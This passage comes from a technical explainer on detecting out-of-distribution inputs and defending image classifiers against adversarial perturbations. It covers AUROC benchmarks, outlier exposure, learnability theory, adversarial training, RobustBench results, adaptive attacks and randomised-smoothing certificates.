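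A working system has to use one threshold, so researchers also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, but they disagree about which inputs are the positives. Zhang and colleagues count outliers as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of outliers. Li and colleagues count familiar inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The same detector can have very different FPR@95 values under the two definitions, although its AUROC is the same under both.

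Dietterich's other experiment illustrates the first definition. His group trained an anomaly detector on the letters A and B, then tested whether it could tell new As and Bs from the letters C to Z. To miss fewer than 5% of the unfamiliar letters, it had to reject 50% of the As and Bs. Results under the second definition are similarly poor for more recent image classifiers. Li and colleagues used confidence, energy and two related scores to detect outliers with 14 models trained on ImageNet. On average, these detectors accepted more than 60% of outliers when set to accept 95% of familiar images.

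### Near and far outliers

Outliers differ in how closely they resemble the known classes. If a classifier is trained on photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects, a photograph of another kind of object is a near outlier and a handwritten digit is a far one. The table gives AUROC figures from Zhang and colleagues for CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and for the standard version of ImageNet.

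| Formula | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 80.9% | 79.8% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.7% | 69.4% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| OpenMax | 76.4% | 79.5% | 74.8% | 89.3% |

On ImageNet, energy improves on confidence by about four points for far outliers and makes almost no difference for near ones, so the advantage in the worked example holds only for some outliers. Mahalanobis distance is barely better than guessing on near outliers in ImageNet. The gap between near and far outliers on ImageNet exists partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted the benchmark's outlier collections by how hard they were to detect. On CIFAR-100 they sorted by content, and confidence did slightly worse on the far group than on the near one.

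Newer methods do better on some collections and worse on others. ASH, which sets many of the values in a late layer to zero before the network computes its scores, reached 78.2% on near outliers and 95.7% on far ones for ImageNet. But on near outliers for CIFAR-10 it reached only 75.3%, while plain confidence reached 88.0%. Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best throughout. Their best result on near outliers for ImageNet was 82.2%, from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the network on distorted copies of the images.

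These tests leave out known objects in unfamiliar conditions, a common difficulty on roads. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted images, drawings and other unusual pictures of the known ImageNet classes, and counted rejecting any of them as an error. The AUROC of confidence on near outliers fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most methods lost more than ten points. A detector tuned to reject kangaroos may therefore also reject cars in fog, which the classifier might have labelled correctly.

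Driving systems also have to locate the unfamiliar object. Benchmarks such as Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan test whether a model can identify which pixels belong to an unexpected object in a street scene. A high AUROC over whole photographs is weak evidence of this ability, since lost cargo far down the road may cover only a small part of the image.

### Training with sample outliers

Engineers can also show the network some outliers during training. The most direct way is to add a background class, a label meaning "none of the others", and fill it with assorted images.

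Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, keeps the original K labels. It trains the network to be as uncertain as possible about the sample outliers. Li and colleagues give the quantity to minimise as:

loss = average error on familiar examples + λ · average distance from uniform confidence on sample outliers

Cross-entropy measures both parts. For an outlier, it is the average over the K labels of −log(confidence in that label), and λ sets how much the outliers count. With 98.9%, 0.7% and 0.4% for the three labels, the kangaroo contributes 3.51. The contribution is lowest, at log 3 (about 1.10), when each label gets a third. Training therefore changes the weights to make the three percentages more equal, and a confidence threshold can then detect the kangaroo.

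Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, used the same uniform target and also trained the network to push the length of the feature vector towards zero for sample outliers and above a set minimum for the known classes. If the last layer only multiplies features by weights and adds the results, shrinking the kangaroo's feature vector to a tenth of its length reduces its scores to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05. Confidence in "car" then falls from 98.9% to 45.8%.

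All three methods assume that the outliers in training resemble those the classifier will encounter later. Li and colleagues tested this with a small network that had two ordinary classes, keyboard and porcupine, and a background class made of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the background class because they are similar to cups. It did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. By the same logic, a background class of fallen luggage and loose tyres might do little to help a network detect kangaroos as outliers if it represents them as more similar to pedestrians.

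The larger benchmark shows the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the AUROC for near outliers from 80.3% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to the similarity between the training outliers and one of the near test collections, although they made sure no class appeared in both. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, outlier exposure scored 89.0% for far outliers, slightly below the 90.1% for plain confidence.

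Training for uncertainty can also harm the classifier. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on known classes by more than ten points when conditions were altered. For a car that has to recognise pedestrians in rain, this loss could matter more than better detection of unknown classes.

Engineers can generate outliers instead of collecting them. VOS, the method of Du and colleagues that produced the moose and helicopter examples, creates artificial outliers among the learned features, around the edges of the known classes. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-100, it reached 80.9% for near outliers and 81.3% for far ones. Energy without special training had reached 80.9% and 79.8%, so the artificial outliers added little there.

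### Models without a fixed list of labels

Missing labels are less of a problem if they are easy to add. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text, labels a photograph by comparing it with phrases that a user supplies. An engineer can add "kangaroo" to "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist" without collecting any photographs. Researchers call such models open-vocabulary. Kangaroo is then what Geng and colleagues call an unknown known class for the engineer's system.

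The engineer still has to anticipate kangaroos and add a phrase for them. With only the original three phrases, CLIP has to choose among them, and softmax over the three similarities has the same flaw as before. The engineer could add thousands of other nouns and reject any image that matches one of them better than it matches the original three phrases. This would catch many more objects, but it would also make a real pedestrian more likely to match the wrong word and be rejected.

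Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with a network of the same basic design trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet. CLIP was substantially better at detecting far outliers, but the results on near outliers were inconclusive. A classifier built on DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels, did better than the ordinary network in every detection test. Broad training therefore helps even when the list of labels stays fixed, probably because the model learns distinctions that the labels don't require.

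Newer vision-language models can describe an image in free text, so they don't need a fixed list of classes. *OODBench* (2026) tested such models on 40,000 object-category pairs, chosen because the objects fall outside the usual distribution. Performance dropped notably even when the categories were common. An open vocabulary therefore removes only part of the problem, because a model can still fail to recognise an object when the right word is in its vocabulary.

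### When outliers are rare

Suppose one in every 10,000 objects on a road belongs to an outlier class, and a detector catches 80% of outliers and wrongly rejects 5% of familiar objects. A million objects include 100 outliers and 999,900 familiar objects. The detector misses 20 of the outliers. It raises 80 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 626 is real.

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.008% while the detection rate stayed the same. The AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it does not depend on how common outliers are. The benchmarks also contain a much higher proportion of outliers than a road does. One of the ImageNet tests by Zhang and colleagues uses 49,000 outlier images and 45,000 familiar ones.

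The same calculation gives a much better result for Dietterich's insect classifier. If a fifth of the objects in a stream sample were leaves, twigs and other unfamiliar things, 1,000 objects would include 200 outliers. If the rule missed 20% of the outliers and wrongly flagged 20% of the other objects, it would raise 160 true alarms and 160 false ones. A biologist might accept that, since checking 320 images is less work than checking 1,000.

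One response is to reject an object only when two detectors both flag it. If their errors were independent, two detectors with the rates above would catch 64 of the 100 outliers and reject about 2,500 familiar objects. That would remove 95% of the false alarms, but about 39 in 40 of the remaining alarms would still be false. Assuming independence is also optimistic. Li and colleagues added a confidence score to a Mahalanobis score, and the combination was not consistently better than either score alone. Both scores fail on the same image when the network gives a dog almost the same learned features as a cat.

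A system can also wait for more evidence. Dietterich points out that detection is easier if the system can compare a group of recent inputs with the group before it. This can reveal that a car has entered a region with different traffic, but it is less useful for detecting a single kangaroo because it works only after a delay.

### What theory can promise

Benchmarks cover only the outliers that somebody collected, so theorists have looked for guarantees that hold more widely. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended their own conference paper of 2022 on this question. They consider a set of possible situations, each consisting of a distribution of familiar inputs and a distribution of outliers. The algorithm sees n familiar examples and no outliers. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm meets the following condition in every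 situation in the set:

average of [the algorithm's error − the lowest achievable error] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows

For ordinary classification, theorists can prove results of this kind without restricting the distributions. Fang and colleagues proved that this is impossible for outlier detection. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input could either belong to a known class or be an outlier, but they also found impossible cases without overlap.

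If none of the training photographs shows a three-wheeled car, three-wheelers could be rare members of the familiar distribution or an outlier class. The training photographs are the same in both situations, so the algorithm produces the same detector, which is wrong in one of them. More photographs would settle this case, but for any finite collection there are other objects that could be either.

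Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable under some restrictions. For fully connected neural networks, if the familiar and outlier classes don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a 100-by-100 greyscale image has 256^10,000 possible versions, so meeting it is little reassurance in practice. Detection is also learnable when outlier images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that no algorithm will work everywhere and that different settings need different ones.

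Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed can depend on the situation, with no limit fixed in advance. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between outliers and familiar inputs does not guarantee that detection can be learned. But if every outlier is more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar input, detection can be learned with a simple rule that accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. This rule accepts no outliers, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar inputs as the number of examples grows. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the number of examples needed can be bounded in advance.

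For near outliers τ is small, so a guarantee under this rule requires training examples that cover the familiar region very densely. Dividing the range of each of 100 features into only ten steps gives 10^100 cells. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of such a space, which may be why detectors work as well as they do, but nobody has measured τ for the objects on a road.

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) takes a different approach and assumes that engineers have some outliers but don't know which ones they are. They need a clean sample of familiar inputs and an unlabelled sample in which a share a of the inputs are outliers. For a threshold t, let F_in, F_mix and F_out be the shares of familiar, unlabelled and outlier inputs that a detector would accept. The unlabelled sample is a mixture of the other two groups, so:

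F_out = [F_mix − (1 − a)·F_in] / a

Suppose that a is 1% and that the threshold accepts 95% of the clean sample and 94.3% of the unlabelled one. By the formula, the threshold accepts (0.943 − 0.9405)/0.01 = 25% of outliers, so the detector catches the other 75%. Engineers can calculate this without having to identify any outliers, and can adjust the threshold until the estimate reaches their target. With enough data, the method guarantees with high probability that the true detection rate is at least the target minus a small margin.

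The guarantee holds only if engineers know an upper limit on a and later outliers follow the same distribution as those in the unlabelled sample. It covers only the detection rate, so the number of false alarms may be high. Dividing by a also magnifies sampling errors. If chance had raised the share accepted from 94.3% to 94.4%, the estimate would have risen from 25% to 35%. In one of the paper's experiments with a at 1%, the basic version of the method caught an average of 71.9% of outliers with samples of 100 and 91.1% with samples of 10,000. With a at 10%, samples of 100 were enough to catch 89.8%. If outliers are one in 10,000, as in the road example, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the share accepted would change the estimate by 1,000 points, so the samples would have to be very large.

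### The "wrong question" objection

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors measure the wrong things, which is a more basic fault than weak formulas. Confidence and energy are meant to show whether the network is unsure which known label to give, and Mahalanobis distance shows whether the input's learned features are unusual. Neither is the same as testing whether the input comes from a different distribution. Training a network to separate cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane.

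In one demonstration, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks labelled 95% of new images from those classes correctly, but its learned features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing. The opposite error occurs with photographs that come from the training distribution but contain several objects. The network is rightly unsure which label to give, so a confidence threshold tends to reject these photographs. The AUROC for telling them from real outliers was only about 60%.

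To find out how much a better formula could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the learned features of both familiar images and outliers, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on difficult outliers, and the best ordinary detectors did worse. They call the shortfall irreducible, which seems too strong because their classifier was linear, and a non-linear one might separate features that a linear one cannot. The gap between their classifier and the ordinary detectors is better evidence of how much a better formula could achieve. Much of that gap disappeared when they chose the most relevant combinations of features for each outlier collection, but combinations chosen for one collection made detection worse on others.

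Collecting more data from familiar classes does not fix this, and it makes some methods worse. One popular approach trains several networks and treats disagreement among them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. With enough familiar examples, the networks come to agree, and they can agree even on an unfamiliar input, such as a kangaroo. Li and colleagues tested a related method and found that detection got worse as training data increased.

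A detector that models the distribution of familiar inputs directly and rejects rare ones can also rank inputs wrongly. In a one-dimensional example from the same paper, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An input at −3 is much rarer among familiar inputs than an input at 2, so the detector would reject −3 first. It should reject 2 first, because an input at 2 is about 7.4 times as likely among outliers as among familiar inputs, while at −3 the ratio is about 0.0003.

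The detectors can still be useful despite this objection. An AUROC of 95.7% on far outliers shows that unfamiliar classes often get unusual scores, and an engineer may not mind that the connection is indirect. But Li and colleagues show that such results may not carry over to outliers that were not in the test. They recommend developing methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on what the outliers look like and how common they are, so any such method would also need assumptions about the objects missing from the training data.

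## Defending against altered inputs within a stated limit

A photograph of a car still shows a car after an attacker has slightly changed its pixels, so the correct label is one of the classifier's classes. A detector could reject the photograph, but the correct label would be more useful to a driving system. Researchers have two main ways to keep the label correct. Adversarial training trains the classifier on attacked images, and certified defences come with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the label.

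### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises a classifier's average error on the training images. Adversarial training minimises its average error on the worst altered versions of those images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective in this form:

minimise over weights θ: average over examples (x, y) of [maximum over allowed changes δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

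Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ a change to the pixels, f_θ the classifier with weights θ, and L the measure of error. The inner step, the maximum, holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed change that causes the most error. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. Training alternates between the two because the updated weights are vulnerable to different changes.

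For the linear classifier with 10,000 features, the inner step can be solved exactly. The absolute values of the classifier's weights add up to 100, so a limit of 0.08 per feature allows a change that lowers a score of 5 by 8, to −3. Suppose adversarial training finds other weights, whose absolute values add up to 40 and which give the same image a score of 4. The worst change within the limit now lowers the score by 3.2, to 0.8, and the label stays correct. The unaltered image scores slightly lower than before because the new weights make less use of features that helped a little but that an attacker could exploit.

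In a neural network the inner step can only be approximate. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

new δ = clip[δ + α · sign(gradient of the error)]

The search starts from a random change. After each step of size α, it clips any pixel change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, or eight grey levels per pixel.

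The worst change to an image shifts as the weights change, so training on these altered images might not reduce the worst-case error. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and four colleagues, addresses this with Danskin's theorem. For smooth functions, the gradient at the worst altered image gives a direction for adjusting the weights that lowers the worst-case error. ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere, and ten steps may not find the worst change, so the theorem supports the method but does not guarantee its result. A network that withstands the search used in training can still make errors that a better search would find.

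### Why the attacker needs a budget

The inner step needs a definite set of changes to search. A perturbation budget defines that set, which turns possible tampering with the image into a known unknown that engineers can generate examples of and test.

The size of the budget also matters. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 in the maximum norm can turn every photograph into the same mid-grey rectangle, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle. No classifier could then get more than 10% right on a test with ten equally common classes. This is an extreme case of Dietterich's warning about unrestricted opponents. The usual budgets are far smaller, at 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (about 0.016) for ImageNet.

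Adversarial training is a form of robust optimisation, which looks for the decision that does best when an opponent sets the uncertain quantities. Dietterich recommends solving such a problem with several budgets for the opponent to see the trade-off between protection and performance. In the lorry example, the planner gives up five crates for each extra 100 kg in the opponent's budget, up to 200 kg. The planner can use these results to compare levels of caution, but still has to choose one.

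The opponent can also stand for uncertainty about probabilities. Dietterich describes a planner who maximises the average result in the worst 10% of cases instead of the average over all cases. Chow and colleagues proved that this planner chooses the same plan as one facing an opponent who can distort the probabilities of events. The opponent can distort the probabilities along any sequence of events by a combined factor of at most 10.

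### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defended classifiers under the same budgets. It tests them with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly both unaltered and under all four attacks. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that it labels correctly.

The ImageNet figures below come from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a study of 186 models from the leaderboard. The others come from RobustBench itself.

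| Test | Classifier | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Leading entry | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | Leading entry | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Adversarial training clearly works, since the ordinary network classifies no images correctly under attack. But the best CIFAR-10 network still fails on more than a quarter of the images, even though they are small photographs in only ten classes. Accuracy under attack is higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100 at least partly because the allowed alteration is half as large. Progress on the leaderboard has also slowed. The CIFAR-10 record from 2024 had not been beaten by April 2026, and Bunzel found no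 model on RobustBench newer than 2024.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same design where published figures existed. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Against the best ordinary classifier of any design, the gaps were 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points. These larger gaps overstate the loss of accuracy due to robustness, because they also reflect differences in design and training data. The same-design comparison relies on published accuracies, and the ordinary networks may have had different training schedules.

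Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of inputs are attacked, the 2024 record holder gets more labels right than the ordinary CIFAR-10 network when:

73.71·q > (94.78 − 93.68)·(1 − q)

This holds when q is above about 1.5%, or above about 15% for the 2017 network. The comparison treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that every attack is as strong as AutoAttack. The ordinary network might still be better for a car that meets almost no attackers, unless an error under attack is much more serious than an everyday one.

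Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is inherent, but others have reported training methods that reduce it. *Generalist++* (2025) combines ordinary and adversarial training. For a ResNet-50, a widely used network design, it slightly improved both measures on ImageNet, raising clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and robust accuracy by 0.92 points. MixedNUTS, another entry on RobustBench, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 95.19%, higher than that of the ordinary network in the table, but its robust accuracy is 69.71%, four points below the record.

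### More data and computing power

Much of the improvement since 2017 has come from larger networks and far more training images. The record CIFAR-10 network used 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 times the size of the original training set, and its training took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. The inner step accounts for much of this computation, since a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much. Researchers often use fewer attack steps on larger images to reduce computation. For ImageNet, Generalist++ and the models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three steps instead of ten.

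To find out how far scale could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect synthetic data, it reduces to:

error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E does not. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations, about a billion times as many as the record network used.

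Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and better methods could change the curve. The same study found that earlier record holders had used their computing power inefficiently. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59%, about one percentage point better than one with 267 million weights trained with the same amount of computing. Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, also found that extra computing power helps adversarial training less than ordinary training. They had difficulty reproducing some of the best methods exactly, which suggests that results depend on small details of the set-up.

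Scale also helps with input changes that aren't optimised against the classifier's weights. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on random noise, masks, altered objects, image corruptions and changes of style. Using ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and making the model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. These tests do not search for the worst change within a budget, so they are weak evidence about robust accuracy as RobustBench defines it.

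Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the slow progress. They started from random noise and changed it until a network was more than 90% confident in a chosen class, then repeated this many times to sample the set of images that the network assigns to the class. They measured in how many directions the set varies:

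effective dimension = (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

Each λ is the variance in one direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is 10. Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class gave about 10, but the images an ordinary network assigned to that class gave about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into the wrong class. Such a set also contains a vast number of noise images that belong to no class, which links adversarial inputs to the overconfidence on outliers described earlier.

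Across 18 networks, those with lower dimensions had higher robust accuracy, as this explanation predicts. But even the most robust networks had dimensions far from those of real photographs. The correlation does not show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. The fixed 90% threshold also complicates the comparison, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about CIFAR-10 photographs they label correctly.

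### Testing a defence with attacks made for it

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure because, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, a stronger attack may succeed on images where the existing attacks failed. The gap between the two can be large if a defence makes harmful changes harder to find without removing them.

MeanSparse, a component added to a trained network, replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker might use. Researchers announced it in 2024 as a new record, reporting that it raised one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%. RobustBench now gives 68.94% as the best known estimate for the defended network, so the addition appears to have made it less robust.

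The first evaluation was too favourable because its attacks relied on gradients. Where MeanSparse replaces a range of values with one average, a slight change to the input doesn't change the component's output, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. The stronger evaluation used the real network's outputs but computed gradients with a smooth approximation of the component. This is an adaptive attack, because designing it requires knowing how the defence works.

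Some defences need to be tested with additional attacks. One CIFAR-10 entry added a component based on differential equations to an existing robust network and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Its score fell to 64.20% when evaluators also tried altered images made using the original network. The original network's weaknesses carried over, so the attack did not have to find a way through the new component.

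RobustBench says that adaptive evaluations take a long time and can't be standardised, because each defence needs its own. It argues that a fixed set of attacks can still estimate robustness accurately if the leaderboard limits which defences can enter. For example, the leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each input, because these often make gradients harder to follow without adding much robustness. These limits are not enough on their own, since MeanSparse met them and still lost more than three points of robust accuracy to an adaptive attack. RobustBench also accepts results from outside attacks and lists the lowest figure alongside AutoAttack's.

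Later papers don't always use corrected figures. Bunzel describes another network with MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. RobustBench lists that network's best known figure as 73.10%, which is lower than the 73.71% for the same network without MeanSparse. The leading ImageNet entry also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% may be too high as well because it is an AutoAttack result.

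### Certificates from random noise

A certified defence proves that no harmful change exists within some distance of the input, rather than searching for one. Exact methods can determine whether such a change exists, but in 2019 they could not handle networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the first tight guarantee for it.

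The method builds a new "smoothed" classifier from an existing one. It makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and runs the existing classifier on each copy. The most common label is the smoothed classifier's answer. Let pA be the probability of this label and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change if the attacker's change has a Euclidean size below:

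R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, 99% of a bell curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations and 1% lies below −2.33. With σ at 0.5, pA at 0.99 and pB at 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If the vote were closer, with pA at 0.6 and pB at 0.3, the radius would be 0.19.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced these probabilities. With two labels, if an attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by the same amount. The top label loses the most votes if the existing classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. Its probability then falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − (size of δ)/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This stays above one half as long as the shift is smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(pA), which is the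 radius the formula gives for two labels. Because a classifier with that boundary could exist, the guarantee is tight, meaning that no proof could give a larger radius without more information about the classifier.

For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. The earlier example has a score of 5 and weights with a Euclidean length of 1, so the nearest error is at a distance of 5. With σ at 2, the noise gives the score a standard deviation of 2. Then pA is Φ(2.5), or 99.4%, and R is 2 × 2.5 = 5. The attack described earlier had a Euclidean size of 8, well outside this radius.

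Random noise can prove that a prediction is stable within a stated radius, even though tests with random noise could miss this classifier's weakness for years. The difference lies in the amount of noise and the number of copies. Engineers cannot calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so they estimate a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, they can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 99.993%, which supports a radius of about 3.8σ. With the small noise of the earlier test, where σ was 0.08, the certified radius would be only about 0.3. Larger noise can certify a larger radius, but only if the classifier still recognises the object through it.

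The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show the drawback of such defenses. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the stated one.

| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

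A radius of 1 allows one pixel value to change from black to white, or 1,000 values to change by eight grey levels each. But an ImageNet input usually has 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours), and a change of 4/255 to all of them has a Euclidean size of about 6.1. None of the radii in the table covers all the changes that RobustBench allows for ImageNet, so the certified figures are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

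A certified label can still be wrong. If the smoothed classifier labels a kangaroo "car" in 99% of noisy copies, the certificate guarantees that small changes to the image will leave the label as "car". The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a system that skips the noisy copies to save time loses it. There is also a small chance, which engineers set in advance, that the sample of noisy copies was misleading and the certificate is wrong. A rotation or a sticker may change the image by far more than R, and the guarantee does not cover such changes.

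When a certificate and an attack use the same budget, the certificate gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy and the attack gives an upper bound. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network, trained with a certification method, that has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. A stronger attack within the same budget could therefore lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. But this network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

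### Is a pixel budget the right limit?

The limit is meant to allow only changes that leave the correct label unchanged, but some changes within it make the original object unrecognisable. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 altered CIFAR-10 images that their record-setting network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to label the images, and the team classed 727 as invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the human labellers gave the same wrong label.

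If people labelled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the scaling formula predicts. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The share of invalid images is uncertain because the study was small and its participants knew its purpose. But they did much worse on the altered images than on the originals, which suggests that the attack had hidden or replaced the object in many of them.

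The budget also excludes many changes that people would barely notice, because pixel norms measure differences in pixel values, which are a poor guide to how similar two pictures look. Brightening a whole photograph by ten grey levels exceeds the CIFAR-10 budget. Moving a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel changes some pixels by their full range of 1, about 32 times the budget.

Real attackers have other limits. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change a small area greatly but cannot control the rest of the image. A spammer can write a new message instead of altering an old one, and malware has to keep working but need not resemble the original file. These attackers often have no reason to make their changes invisible, because nobody will compare the result with an unaltered version. A suitable threat model would describe what they can do and what they need to preserve,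 which is harder to express as a single number.

RobustBench defends research on pixel norms partly because it has been useful elsewhere, for example in making networks easier to interpret and more robust to some kinds of change that were not in their training. Another reason is that an attacker who controls the digital image can make small pixel changes as well as larger ones, so a classifier that fails on changes within 8/255 also fails against this attacker. A low score on RobustBench is therefore informative, but a high score is weaker evidence because it doesn't show how the classifier handles attacks outside that limit.

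## Detectors when the attacker knows about them

A car's image classifier already needs a detector for unfamiliar inputs, such as kangaroos. If that detector also flagged adversarially altered photographs as unfamiliar, engineers could avoid adversarial training. Researchers have pursued this idea since at least 2016. Some early results were encouraging, but the attacks in those tests were not designed to evade the detector. Attackers who take the detector into account have usually defeated it.

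### The case for a single detector

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) that adversarial inputs must differ statistically from the training data, because otherwise a classifier that had learned the training data well would label them correctly. They hoped this difference would end the arms race between attacks and defences.

They tried two ways of using it, on handwritten digits, Android apps and medical data. A statistical test could distinguish a batch of about 50 adversarial inputs from ordinary ones, but it could not identify the adversarial inputs in a mixed batch, and a car has to classify images one at a time. They therefore added an output class to the classifier and trained it on adversarial inputs, much as engineers train a background class on assorted outliers. The extra class caught more than 80% of adversarial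 inputs on two of the three datasets. On the third it caught few, but the changes needed to mislead the classifier grew by 150%.

Methods designed for outliers also seemed to help detect adversarial inputs. OpenMax rejected some adversarially altered images because their scores for the other labels did not fit the usual pattern for the top-ranked class. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed using Mahalanobis distance to detect both outliers and adversarial attacks.

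The weak point in the statistical argument is that adversarial inputs have no single distribution. Each attack produces its own, and an extra class trained on existing attacks learns to recognise those attacks. An attacker who knows about the extra class can look for inputs that avoid it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that later work had shown their approach to be vulnerable to attacks that use more computation.

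### Where an altered input lands

Biggio and Roli pointed out that a detector can catch an altered input that lands where training examples are scarce, but not one whose features match those of another class. The earlier example of Mahalanobis distance, where two unrelated features of cars have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, shows why. If both features follow bell curves and the detector rejects anything with a distance above 6, it rejects about 5% of real cars.

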